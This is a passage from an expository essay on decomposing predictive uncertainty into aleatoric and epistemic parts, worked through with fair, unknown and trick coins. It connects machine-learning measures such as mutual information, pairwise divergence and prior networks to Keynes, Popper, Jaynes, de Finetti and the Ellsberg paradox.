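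The predictor still affects the published split, because the scheme defines the aleatoric part as the predictor's entropy. If the average stands in for the truth and is also used as the prediction, the unknown coin's 1 bit is entirely aleatoric. If a fresh draw is used as the prediction instead, 0.721 bits are aleatoric and 0.279 are epistemic.

Schweighofer and colleagues prefer their order because nobody knows the true model, so nobody can predict with it. But log loss only assumes that the outcome comes from the true distribution, not that the forecaster uses the true model. The published order also gives an infinite total for the trick coin when someone announces 1/2 and thinks either candidate may be true, even though their log loss will be exactly 1 bit whichever way the coin lands. For forecasting, the log-loss order used in *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) is more sensible.

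The reversed order measures how implausible a model's outputs are in reality. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* defends it as a way to penalize hallucination, where a model confidently produces outputs that are very unlikely under the true distribution. Hallucination is a reasonable concern for a system that generates text, but it differs from uncertainty about the next outcome.

### Roughly twice the mutual information

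When the candidates are close together, the pairwise measures add little to the standard ones. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* proves that the pairwise divergence is then about twice the mutual information. For a yes/no outcome, this is because the divergence between two nearby values is approximately their squared difference divided by 2θ̄(1−θ̄), in natural-log units. Mutual information compares each candidate with the mean, which gives an average squared difference of Var(θ), while pairwise divergence compares two independent candidates, which gives 2 Var(θ). Under squared error, the factor of two is exact for every Q.

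| Second-level distribution | Mutual information (bits) | Pairwise divergence (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 2.03 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.035 | 0.072 | 2.05 |
| Bag with θ = 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.600 | 2.16 |
| Unknown coin | 0.279 | 0.721 | 2.59 |
| Trick coin | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |

Both measures would therefore rank images by epistemic uncertainty in almost the same order as long as the networks roughly agree. They give different results when some networks confidently contradict each other, which is also when pairwise divergence is most sensitive to a single extreme prediction.

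### For Beta distributions, pairwise divergence measures the evidence

If Q is a Beta distribution, the pairwise divergence has a simple formula. It is easiest to derive using natural logarithms, which give the divergence in nats (1 nat is 1.443 bits). The derivation uses the digamma function ψ, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and only one of its properties, ψ(x+1) = ψ(x) + 1/x.

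Write s for α + β. The average of ln θ under Beta(α, β) is ψ(α) − ψ(s), and the average of ln(1−θ) is ψ(β) − ψ(s). The mean of θ is α/s, so

pairwise cross-entropy = ψ(s) − (α/s) ψ(α) − (β/s) ψ(β)

The expected entropy has a similar closed form, which *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of evidential deep learning, gives for Dirichlet distributions in general:

expected entropy = ψ(s+1) − (α/s) ψ(α+1) − (β/s) ψ(β+1)

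Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only the 1/x terms:

pairwise divergence = −1/s + (α/s)(1/α) + (β/s)(1/β) = 1/s = 1/(α+β)

With K outcomes and a Dirichlet distribution, the same steps give K − 1 divided by the sum of the parameters.

The pairwise divergence of a Beta distribution does not depend on its mean when the total count is fixed. Starting with the unknown coin, seeing nine heads and nine tails gives Beta(10, 10), while seeing one head and seventeen tails gives Beta(2, 18). Both have a pairwise divergence of 1/20 nat, or 0.072 bits, because both reflect eighteen tosses. Their pairwise cross-entropies differ, at 1.037 and 0.508 bits, because the expected entropy depends on the mean.

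The approximation for nearby candidates puts the pairwise divergence at Var(θ) / (θ̄(1−θ̄)). The variance of a Beta distribution is θ̄(1−θ̄)/(s+1), so the mean cancels and leaves 1/(s+1), which is close to the exact answer. It cancels because a Beta distribution with a given amount of evidence is narrower when its mean is near 0 or 1, and log loss penalizes differences there more heavily by the same factor.

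Each toss adds 1 to α or β, which lowers the pairwise divergence whatever the result. For the unknown coin, it falls from 0.721 bits to 0.481 after one toss and 0.361 after two. The entropy of the average, by contrast, returns to its starting value after a head and a tail. The pairwise total can also rise during learning, for example from 0.890 bits after three heads to 1.050 after a tail on the fourth toss.

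The formula also casts doubt on an explanation of the infinite values in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. The inf­inite values, *Subjective Risk Decomposition* suggests, come from a gap between the ordinary average of the candidates and their normalized geometric average, so the measure can increase without any more real disagreement. For Beta(a, a), both averages are 1/2 and the gap is zero. Yet the pairwise divergence is 1/(2a), which grows without limit as a shrinks and the mass moves towards the trick coin. In this case the increase comes from disagreement among the candidates.

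### Muller's link to subjective logic

Muller, in *An Unforeseen Equivalence between Uncertainty and Entropy*, proved the same formula by a longer route while studying trust between agents. In the models he considers, another agent keeps its bargains with an unknown probability θ, and each dealing with the agent is like a coin toss. Subjective logic, a formalism for such judgements, replaces Q with three numbers that sum to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After n observations starting from a flat Q, the uncertainty is

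u = r/(n + r)

where the constant r sets how quickly uncertainty gives way to evidence. With r = 1, an agent who has kept nine bargains and broken one gets a belief of 9/11, a disbelief of 1/11 and an uncertainty of 1/11.

Since α + β = n + 2, the pairwise divergence is 1/(n+2) nats. With r = 2, subjective logic's uncertainty is 2/(n+2), exactly twice as much, so the two differ only in their unit. But Muller uses r = 1 by default, which gives 1/(n+1), and no change of unit turns this into 1/(n+2). Before any observations the values are 1 and 1/2, and after one observation they are 1/2 and 1/3. He counts them as equivalent because the inverse of each is a linear function of the amount of evidence. In practice this means that they rank Beta distributions in the same order. (His theorem also multiplies by the logarithm of the base where it should divide. In nats this makes no difference, but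 in bits it would give the unknown coin 0.347 instead of 0.721.)

The pairwise divergence is useful in practice because we can compute it even for distributions that are not Beta distributions and have no count of observations to read off. Suppose an adviser who is honest with probability 2/3 reports eight kept bargains and one broken one. The report would give an uncertainty of 0.1 if we knew it was honest, but we learn nothing from it if the adviser is lying. Q is then a mixture of Beta(9, 2) and the flat distribution. Its pairwise divergence is 0.349 nats, which converts to an uncertainty of 0.535 on Muller's default scale.

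Another of his examples mixes Beta(3, 1), Beta(2, 2) and Beta(1, 3) in equal parts. Each represents two observations, but the mixture is exactly flat and has an uncertainty of 1. This is the right result, because a forecaster learns nothing about an unknown coin if somebody tosses it twice and hides the results.

The conversion fails for any Q whose candidates disagree more than those for the unknown coin. Subjective logic caps uncertainty at 1, and Muller's scale reaches that cap at a divergence of 1/2 nat. Beta(0.5, 0.5) has a divergence of 1 nat, which converts to infinity, and Beta(0.4, 0.4) converts to −5. Muller avoids the problem for single agents by starting from a flat Q, so that neither parameter falls below 1. Within that family, pairwise divergence indicates how much evidence lies behind a forecast. For other distributions, it is better to read it as the extra log loss from using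 one candidate when another is true.

### The differential entropy of Q

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, trained networks that output a Dirichlet distribution as Q. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes how Q should depend on the input. Q should concentrate near a corner of the simplex for a clear image, be sharp around a mixed prediction for an image that could belong to several classes, and be flat for an image unlike anything in the training data. An ambiguous image is like the fair coin and an unfamiliar one is like the unknown coin, and the entropy of the average does not distinguish the two cases.

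One of the measures they used for this purpose was the differential entropy of Q, which for a yes/no outcome with density q(θ) is

h(Q) = −∫ q(θ) log₂ q(θ) dθ

The differential entropy of Q measures how evenly Q spreads over the possible values of θ. Its highest value is 0, for the flat distribution, and it is minus infinity for both the fair coin and the trick coin. This suits the detection of unfamiliar images, since it ranks the unknown coin highest.

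Differential entropy depends on how we write θ. We could replace the probability of heads with its log-odds, λ = ln(θ/(1−θ)). This describes the same coin and the same beliefs, but it adds −E[log₂(θ(1−θ))] to the differential entropy, and that amount depends on Q.

| Second-level distribution | Differential entropy, probability scale | Differential entropy, log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0 bits | 2.885 bits |
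| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | −0.349 bits | 3.651 bits |

On the log-odds scale, the unknown coin no longer has the highest value. As Beta(a, a) approaches the trick coin, its differential entropy falls without limit on the probability scale but rises without limit on the log-odds scale. A user therefore has to justify the choice of scale before using differential entropy to measure ignorance. The maximum also depends on the number of outcomes. On the probability scale, the flat Dirichlet distribution has a differential entropy of 0 bits for two outcomes and −18.5 bits for ten, so we can't compare the uncertainty of a yes/no prediction with that of a ten-way classification.

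Differential entropy also does not reflect what the values of θ imply for the outcome. Muller compares a Q that is uniform from 0.5 to 1 with one that is uniform over the lower half of every tenth of the scale (0 to 0.05, 0.1 to 0.15, and so on). Each rules out half the interval, so each has a differential entropy of −1 bit. With the first, a forecaster who calls heads can expect to be right 75% of the time. The second gives an averaged prediction of 0.475, so it is almost useless for calling the toss.

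Muller's further objection is weaker. He requires uncertainty to fall with every observation, but differential entropy can rise as evidence accumulates. Someone who starts with the unknown coin and sees seven heads has Beta(8, 1), with a differential entropy of −1.738 bits. A tail on the eighth toss gives Beta(8, 2) and raises the entropy to −1.147 bits. However, the surprising tail does leave θ less precisely known, since its standard deviation rises from 0.099 to 0.121. Muller's requirement makes sense for a measure of the amount of evidence, but not for a measure of how narrowly the evidence confines θ.

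For a Dirichlet network, both differential entropy and the pairwise measures depend on the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, which Malinin and Gales call the precision. Doubling every parameter sharpens Q but leaves its mean unchanged. Ordinary training with log loss fits only the mean and leaves the precision undetermined, so Malinin and Gales had to change the training objective to make the network sharp on some inputs and flat on others. When such a network returns a flat Q for a strange image, it is reproducing a target its designers chose. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* uses the flat Dirichlet as that target because it has the highest differential entropy of any Dirichlet, which is true only when the entropy is computed on the probability scale.

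## What the average leaves out: the weight of evidence and repeated outcomes

Long before the dispute in machine learning, philosophers asked whether one probability can express everything a person believes about a proposition. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared two urns of black and white balls. One holds equal numbers of each colour, and the proportions in the other are unknown. Keynes gave drawing a white ball a probability of 1/2 in both cases, but he thought the argument for 1/2 had more weight for the first urn. The fair coin and the unknown coin differ in much the same way.

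### The weight of evidence

For Keynes, the probability of a proposition reflects the balance of evidence for and against it, while weight reflects how much relevant evidence there is. A new observation can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. Nine heads and nine tails leave the unknown coin's probability of heads at 1/2, but the forecaster now has eighteen tosses supporting it. Keynes admitted he was unsure how much importance to attach to weight, and he had no rule for taking it into account when choosing between two bets.

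Some philosophers doubt that new evidence always adds weight. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* recounts an objection from Jochen Runde, who argues that new evidence might show that our evidence is more limited than we thought. When a coin lands tails after a long run of heads, for example, we have more evidence but know θ less precisely. Weight therefore rises if it means the amount of evidence, but falls if it means how precisely the evidence determines θ. Unlike the variance of θ, which rises in this example, the pairwise divergence of a Beta distribution falls with every toss and so tracks weight in Keynes's sense.

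In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), James Joyce also separates the balance of evidence from its weight, which he measures through a person's beliefs about objective chances. With little evidence, belief is spread over many possible chances, and as evidence accumulates it tends to concentrate around one of them. Joyce measures this concentration by summing the squared distances between each possible chance and the person's current probability, each weighted by how likely that chance is. This sum is the variance of θ, which Sale and colleagues later used as their measure of epistemic uncertainty.

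### Popper's paradox and resilience

Karl Popper thought that this feature of evidence refuted the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. In an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he imagined a penny we know nothing about, so the probability of heads on some future toss is 1/2. We then receive a report on millions of tosses, almost exactly half of them heads, and the probability is still 1/2. By the usual definition, evidence that leaves a probability unchanged is irrelevant, so the best evidence anyone could have about the penny is irrelevant to how it will land. Popper called this the paradox of ideal evidence.

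The report is irrelevant only to a single toss considered by itself. Someone who treats the penny as an unknown coin gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/3 before reading the report, the average of θ² when θ is uniform, and 1/4 afterwards. The report also changes how the person should respond to new tosses. Before it, seeing one head would have raised the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, but now it hardly changes that probability. Richard Jeffrey answered Popper along these lines in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). His answer seems to dissolve the paradox, although it means accepting that the number 1/2 does not express everything the person believes.

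In the late 1970s, Brian Skyrms proposed a measure of how stable a probability is, which he called resilience. To calculate it, we list some statements that might turn out to be true, find the largest change that learning any combination of them would make to the probability, and subtract that change from 1. We exclude combinations that logically imply that the outcome will or won't happen. If the list contains only the result of one other toss, the fair coin's probability of heads has a resilience of 1, because learning that result doesn't change it. The trick coin's probability of heads has a resilience of 0.5, because learning the result changes it from 0.5 to 0 or 1.

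Resilience depends heavily on the list. If the list includes runs of any length, a long enough run of heads will bring the probability close to 1 for the unknown coin, Beta(10, 10) and Beta(100, 100). All three then have a resilience of 0.5, the same as the trick coin, because resilience is based on the worst case, however unlikely that run is.

An average avoids this problem. *Estimate Stability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures stability by the expected divergence between present and future beliefs. A reader objected that this is backwards, because we first need a way to estimate how far our beliefs will move. That is a serious difficulty for a question such as who will win an election, but for a coin we can calculate the estimate from Q. The table compares the two measures, using one more toss as the evidence for resilience and giving the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence in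 bits.

| Coin | Probability of heads after one head | Resilience to one toss | Expected divergence after one toss | Expected divergence after endless tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.524 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.035 |
| Unknown | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.082 | 0.279 |
| Trick | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the mutual information between θ and the next toss. After infinitely many tosses, the forecaster would know θ and predict with it. The expected divergence of that prediction from today's is E_Q[D(θ‖θ̄)], which is the mutual information as it first appeared in the decomposition. The mutual information can therefore be read as a measure of how unstable the present forecast is.

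### Jaynes's A_p distribution

The physicist E. T. Jaynes approached the same problem by building the stability of a belief into the proposition itself. In *Probability Theory* (2003), he contrasts the next toss of a penny with the claim that there was once life on Mars. Someone might give both a probability of 1/2, but a single discovery could greatly change the probability for Mars, while a few more tosses would barely change the one for the penny.

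For a proposition A and a number p, Jaynes defines a new proposition, A_p, by the rule

P(A | A_p, E) = p, whatever the other evidence E

Someone who accepts A_p gives A the probability p regardless of what else they learn. Someone unsure which A_p to accept has a distribution over values of p, and the probability of A is the mean of that distribution. The distribution is the second-level distribution Q when A is "the next toss lands heads" and p is θ. *The Ap Distribution* describes it for two of the three coins. It is a single spike at 1/2 for the fair coin and two half-sized spikes at 0 and 1 for the trick coin.

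The rule cannot hold for every E. If E is a report that the toss landed heads, the probability of A is 1, whatever p was. The definition must therefore specify which evidence it covers, and for a coin the natural choice is all the other tosses. *The Ap Distribution* suggests thinking of A_p as shorthand for an endless supply of evidence that leaves the probability at p. This works for coins because the frequency of heads in a very long run reveals θ but not the result of the next toss.

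It works less well for Mars, where enough evidence would presumably settle whether there was life. A person who thinks so must put all the mass of the A_p distribution on 0 and 1, however carefully they arrived at 1/2, and so must treat every such question like a trick coin. If we count only what the next rover might find, the distribution could run from 0.4 to 0.6. So a second-level distribution for a one-off question is incomplete until someone specifies which evidence counts, and so is any epistemic uncertainty we calculate from it.

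### An argument about gambling machines

David Chapman, a writer with a background in artificial intelligence, used Jaynes's idea in a 2013 LessWrong post to argue that a probability can fail to capture what a person knows. He imagines gambling boxes that take a one-dollar coin and return either two dollars or nothing. A brown box pays out with probability 0.45. Two green boxes look identical, but one pays out with probability 0.9 and the other never does. The player has a hundred coins and one box, and can see the box's colour.

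A coin put into the brown box returns 90 cents on average, so the player should keep all hundred coins. A green box picked at random also pays out on the first coin with probability 0.45, but the player should try it because one payout proves that it is the good box, and each remaining coin then returns $1.80 on average. If the first coin fails, the probability that it is the good box drops to 1/11, and the player should still try a second. After two failures the probability is 1/101, and the player should stop. With this strategy the player ends with $138.61 on average, compared with $100 for not playing. Chapman concluded that a rational player needs a probability of probabilities, or "meta-probability", to tell the boxes apart.

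Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, replied that ordinary probabilities are enough if we assign them to sequences. He compared a coin known to be fair with the unknown coin, which he modeled with Laplace's rule of succession. After k heads in n tosses, this rule gives heads a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) on the next toss. Before any tosses, the probability of heads on any single toss is 1/2 for both coins, but the probabilities of runs of tosses differ. On this view, the instability of an estimate follows from those probabilities, so we don't need to represent it separately.

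A comment on another post, *Knightian uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective*, makes the point more harshly, calling the probability of a probability "a terrible formalism". Its reasoning is that people can know perfectly well what they believe, so they have no need for probabilities about their own degrees of belief. An unstable estimate is simply one that the evidence a person is likely to meet could change a great deal, which makes further investigation valuable. Another participant observes that the four probabilities for two coin flips already determine how strongly the first flip should change one's mind about the second:

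| Coin | Two heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Unknown | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Trick | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the first toss is heads with probability 1/2, and both tosses are heads with probability 1/3. Dividing 1/3 by 1/2 gives 2/3, the updated probability of heads after a first toss of heads, without using θ.

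The objection to beliefs about beliefs is right, but it doesn't apply to Q as this debate uses it, because θ is a fact about the coin or the box. A reply to *Some thoughts on meta-probabilties*, a LessWrong post that defends thinking in such terms, shows how to find the underlying fact in a less tidy case. Someone gives a theory a probability of 0.6, largely because an apparent expert supports it, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the expert is a charlatan. If the theory's probability is 0.65 when the expert is genuine, it must be 0.15 when the expert is not, since 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.6. The two levels represent uncertainty about the expert as well as about the theory.

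The probability of a true-or-false statement does not fully describe how certain a person is about it, though a different reply in that discussion holds that it does. The reply argues that new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false, and that this ratio cannot depend on the person's confidence. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio already contains what we would call confidence in the probability. Suppose the statement is that the second toss lands heads and the evidence is that the first one did. The statement has a probability of 1/2 for all three coins, but the likelihood ratio is 1 for the fair coin, 2 for the unknown coin and infinite for the trick coin.

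Chapman's example also doesn't undermine the argument from expected loss, since a player with only one coin should keep it whichever box they have. He does have a point about convenience. A table of probabilities for sequences of twenty tosses has more than a million entries, while a Beta distribution represents the same beliefs with two numbers. Several commenters defended the two-level description for this reason, and it's a good reason to use Q even if nothing in principle requires it.

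### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had shown in the 1930s when the two descriptions are equivalent. Suppose a forecaster thinks the order of the results carries no information, so that every sequence with the same number of heads is equally probable, and suppose this would remain so however many tosses followed. Statisticians call such a sequence infinitely exchangeable. De Finetti proved that there is then exactly one Q for which

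P(a given sequence with k heads and n − k tails) = E_Q[θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k)]

and that θ is the frequency of heads in the long run. A forecaster who has never thought about probabilities of probabilities, but whose beliefs about sequences meet this condition, has a Q all the same.

Without the requirement that the sequence could continue forever, a suitable Q may not exist. Suppose a hat holds one ticket marked heads and one marked tails, and we draw both. The order carries no information, and each draw is heads with probability 1/2, but two heads are impossible. No Q can reproduce this, because θ² would have to average 0 while θ averaged 1/2.

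The theorem also shows that averaging discards every moment of Q except the mean. The averaged prediction is the probability of one head, which equals that mean. The probability of two heads in a row gives the mean of θ², and therefore the variance, and each longer run of heads gives one more moment. The probabilities of all these runs together determine Q completely.

De Finetti regarded θ as a by-product of beliefs about observable events. In the discussion of *Knightian uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective*, a particle physicist finds this view attractive but hard to extend beyond coins. The gravitational constant, for example, appears in predictions for very different experiments, and it is difficult to see how to define it from those predictions alone. The disagreement matters little for measuring uncertainty, because both sides assign the same probabilities to the same sequences.

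### How the forecast moves as evidence arrives

Suppose a forecaster starts with the unknown coin and sees equal numbers of heads and tails. After 18 tosses Q is Beta(10, 10), and after 198 it is Beta(100, 100).

| Second-level distribution | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 bit | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 1 bit | 0.965 | 0.035 |
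| Beta(100, 100) | 1 bit | 0.996 | 0.004 |

This is a small example of what Popper reported. As the weight of the evidence grows, the first column stays the same and the last column falls towards 0.

Entropy can also rise when an observation is surprising. A forecaster who starts with the unknown coin and sees eight heads has Beta(9, 1), so the probability of another head is 0.9 and the entropy of the average is 0.469 bits. A tail on the ninth toss gives Beta(9, 2), which lowers the probability of heads to 9/11 and raises the entropy to 0.684 bits. The mutual information falls only from 0.061 to 0.060 bits, so the whole increase is in the expected entropy. The coin now looks less predictable, but the forecaster is about as uncertain as before about how predictable it is.

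On average, another flip cannot raise the entropy. A ninth head, which the forecaster thinks nine times as likely as a tail, would lower it to 0.439 bits. The average entropy after the flip, weighted by the probabilities of a head and a tail, is 0.464 bits, slightly below the starting value. As *The Ap Distribution* explains, a person's expected future probability must equal the present one, because anyone who expected to become more confident should be more confident already. Here, 0.9 × 10/11 + 0.1 × 9/11 = 0.9. Because entropy is concave, spreading the possible future forecasts around the present one lowers their average entropy.

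The expected drop, 0.005 bits, is the mutual information between the next toss and the one after it. On average, observing other tosses reduces uncertainty about a toss only to the extent that they carry information about it, and tosses of the fair coin carry no information about each other.

### From one toss to many

If the forecaster has to predict n tosses together, log loss applies to the probability of the whole sequence, and the lowest expected loss is the joint entropy, H(Y₁, …, Yₙ). Once θ is known, the tosses are independent and each contributes H(θ). The decomposition from the single toss therefore becomes

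H(Y₁, …, Yₙ) = n × E_Q[H(θ)] + I(θ; Y₁, …, Yₙ)

where the last term is the information about θ in all n results.

For two tosses, the probabilities in the earlier table give joint entropies of 2 bits for the fair coin, 1.918 for the unknown coin and 1 for the trick coin, so the three coins no longer tie. The fair coin is the most uncertain, even though the forecaster knows it best. The trick coin is the least uncertain because its first toss determines the second, even though a critic of entropy would say there is most left to learn from tossing it. In general, if two second-level distributions have the same mean, the one with the larger variance has the lower two-toss entropy, because its tosses are more strongly correlated.

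Extending the horizon therefore does not produce the total that Wimmer and colleagues wanted, one that increases with ignorance of θ. It does show that the coins tie only in forecasts of a single outcome. Their differences over repeated outcomes can also matter for decisions. Suppose a lighthouse has two lamps from the same batch, needs only one, and each has a probability of 1/2 of failing tonight. If the lamps fail like tosses of a fair coin, the chance of darkness is 1/4. If the batch is like the unknown coin, the chance is 1/3, and if it is like the trick coin, the spare is useless and the chance is 1/2. The keeper is worst off in the trick-coin case, even though it has the lowest joint entropy, because log loss penalizes every unpredicted detail of the sequence, including which lamp fails, while the keeper cares only whether both do.

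The table follows the coins over longer sequences.

| Tosses | Joint entropy, fair coin | Joint entropy, unknown coin | Joint entropy, trick coin | Information about θ, unknown coin | Information about θ, trick coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 | 0.279 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 bits | 1.918 | 1 | 0.476 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 bits | 6.082 | 1 | 1.033 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 bits | 8.446 | 1 | 1.232 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 bits | 74.88 | 1 | 2.74 | 1 |
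| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 725.7 | 1 | 4.38 | 1 |

The unknown coin's joint entropy divided by the number of tosses is 0.845 bits for ten tosses, 0.749 for a hundred and 0.726 for a thousand. It approaches the expected entropy, 0.721 bits, because the information about θ grows far more slowly than the number of tosses. The aleatoric part of the standard decomposition can therefore be interpreted without reference to θ, as the long-run entropy per toss. The mutual information is the entropy of the first toss minus this long-run value.

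### Why the unknown coin has more to teach

The last two columns bear on the intuition behind the original objection. Wimmer and colleagues felt that a forecaster is more ignorant of θ for the unknown coin than for the trick coin, but the mutual information from one toss is higher for the trick coin. Further tosses of the trick coin add no information about θ. Each toss of the unknown coin adds a little, and from the seventh toss onwards its total is higher than the trick coin's.

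The total for the unknown coin grows without limit. Estimating θ twice as precisely takes about four times as many tosses, and each doubling of precision adds one bit, so quadrupling the number of tosses adds about 1 bit. The total for the trick coin can't exceed 1 bit because there are only two possibilities to tell apart.

Longer runs also separate the unknown coin from the bag of two bent coins (θ = 0.8 or 0.2), although the single-toss measures could barely distinguish them. Ten tosses give 0.93 bits of information about the bag's θ, which can never exceed 1 bit, and 1.23 bits about the unknown coin's. The information from a single toss depends mostly on how far apart the candidate values of θ are, but the number of candidates matters more as the number of tosses grows. So the two ideas of ignorance that made the critics' conditions contradict each other correspond roughly to short and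 long runs.

The correspondence is only rough, because even over long runs the flat distribution does not yield the most information about θ. Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts somewhat more mass near 0 and 1, yields about 0.2 bits more, because a given number of tosses pins down θ more precisely when it is extreme. The statistician José Bernardo proposed in 1979 that a prior meant to represent ignorance should be the one under which endless data would provide the most information, and for a coin his rule gives Beta(0.5, 0.5). Anyone who uses information about θ to measure ignorance must therefore choose a number of tosses, and no choice gives a flat Q the highest value.

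### Joint predictions in machine learning

A classifier rarely labels the same image repeatedly, but it often labels many related images, and its errors on them may be correlated. Suppose a network gives each of two nearly identical scans a probability of 1/2 of showing a tumour. These separate predictions don't determine the probability the network assigns to the two scans sharing a diagnosis. That depends on its joint prediction, which assigns a probability to each combination of labels.

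Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, argue that many decisions require such joint predictions. They show that a system can predict each individual outcome accurately and still support poor decisions. This can happen when an action's reward depends on a combination of outcomes, or when a learner chooses repeatedly and learns along the way, as the player does with Chapman's green box. In *The Neural Testbed* (2022), Osband, Wen and colleagues compared methods on simulated data and found that some popular approximations to Bayesian networks predicted single outcomes well but combinations badly. The quality of the joint predictions determined performance on the decision tasks.

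Active learning had already faced a version of this problem. A learner that uses Houlsby and colleagues' method to request a hundred labels at once, scoring each image separately, may choose a hundred near-copies of the same puzzling image. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) addressed this by computing the information that all the labels together give about the parameters, so that a copy adds little. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal later made a broader case for joint predictions in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives* (2022). A network with good joint predictions could take new data into account without retraining, by conditioning on the new labels as one conditions on a toss. After discouraging first experiments, however, they doubted that existing approximations could do this for networks with very many parameters.

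More recent work uses repeated outcomes to measure epistemic uncertainty without constructing Q. In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, giving it one answer as input when it predicts the other. If the model already predicted the true first-level distribution, the extra answer would not change its prediction. The size of any change therefore indicates how much epistemic uncertainty it had. For the unknown coin, a head moves the forecast from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability of two heads is then 1/3, compared with 1/4 if the tosses were independent, and the difference of 1/12 is the variance of θ. In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues apply a related test to language models. They add a model's earlier answers to the prompt, ask the question again, and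 treat a large change in the probabilities as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

Training on pairs requires at least two independent labels for each input, as when several people annotate the same image, but most datasets have only one. Pairs also determine only the mean and variance of Q, so they cannot distinguish the unknown coin from a bag of two bent coins with θ at 0.789 and 0.211, which has the same mean and variance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to larger groups of labels, where each additional label determines one more moment, as in de Finetti's theorem.

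## When the average is not enough for a decision: ambiguity and sets of probabilities

Under the expected-loss argument, only the average prediction matters for a single toss. Yet many people would rather bet on the fair coin than on the unknown one, even when the chosen coin will be tossed only once. If that preference is reasonable, a measure of uncertainty about one outcome may have to depend on more than the average prediction. Some defenders of the preference keep the second-level distribution Q but deny that a decision-maker must average over it, while others deny that Q can represent ignorance at all.

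### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) made the preference famous with an imagined choice between two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A player bets on a colour, draws one ball and wins $100 if it is that colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked had no preference between the colours in either urn. But whichever colour they had to bet on, they wanted to draw from the urn with the known ratio.

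No probabilities can explain these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think the probability of red in the unknown urn is below 1/2. By the same reasoning, the probability of black is also below 1/2, but the two must sum to 1. The choices therefore violate the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected-utility theory in 1954. Ellsberg tried the examples on several leading theorists. Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, while others saw the conflict and kept their preferences, including Savage, at least when Ellsberg last asked him.

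Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity, a quality of information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. He saw that ambiguity could not be another probability, because any evidence about how likely red is should already have gone into the estimate. Keynes had said much the same about weight but had no rule for using it. Ellsberg proposed mixing the expected payoff under the player's best estimate with the expected payoff in the worst case. In his words, people "act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely" than they believe them to be. If the two payoffs count equally, a bet on the unknown urn is worth $25, halfway between the best-estimate payoff of $50 and the worst case of nothing.

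The decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected that a player who may choose the colour can remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to decide between red and black. The chance of winning is then 1/2 whatever the urn holds. Ellsberg's players could not choose both the colour and the urn, and he granted in a footnote that such a strategy might change their answers. But the coin toss helps only a player who evaluates the whole plan in advance. Once the coin has landed and the player holds a bet on red, the chance of winning is as unclear as before.

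### Keeping Q without averaging over it

Someone with a second-level distribution over the contents of the unknown urn faces a two-stage lottery, in which chance determines first the contents and then the ball drawn. The usual rule is to multiply the probabilities of the two stages and treat the result as a single lottery. Economists call this the reduction of compound lotteries, and it replaces Q with its mean. Segal (1987) drops this rule in *The Ellsberg Paradox and Risk Aversion*. The player instead works out what the bet would be worth for each possible θ, then values a lottery whose prizes are those amounts.

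A ticket pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Segal's player discounts a chance p of winning to a smaller weight f(p). With f(p) = p², a ticket on the fair coin is worth £0.25. The trick coin offers an even chance of a ticket that is sure to win, which is also worth £0.25. For the unknown coin, the ticket would be worth £θ² if θ were known, and discounting the probabilities of the possible values in the same way gives £1/6, or about £0.17. The player discounts twice for the unknown coin, because both of its stages involve chance, and only once for each of the other coins.

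In this ranking, the unknown coin is worst and the fair and trick coins are tied. Among the measures discussed so far, only the differential entropy of Q on the probability scale orders the coins this way. It also fits Wimmer and colleagues' feeling that the trick coin's forecaster knows something valuable.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give a different account. Their decision-maker has a utility function u for payoffs and a separate function φ for uncertainty about θ, and values a bet at

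E_Q[φ(E_θ[u])]

If φ is a straight line, the two averages reduce to one and only the mean of Q matters. If φ is concave, meaning it flattens as it rises, the decision-maker dislikes any spread in the expected utilities that leaves their mean unchanged. Klibanoff and colleagues treat Q as a matter of belief and φ as one of taste, so two people can have the same beliefs about a coin and still value bets on it differently.

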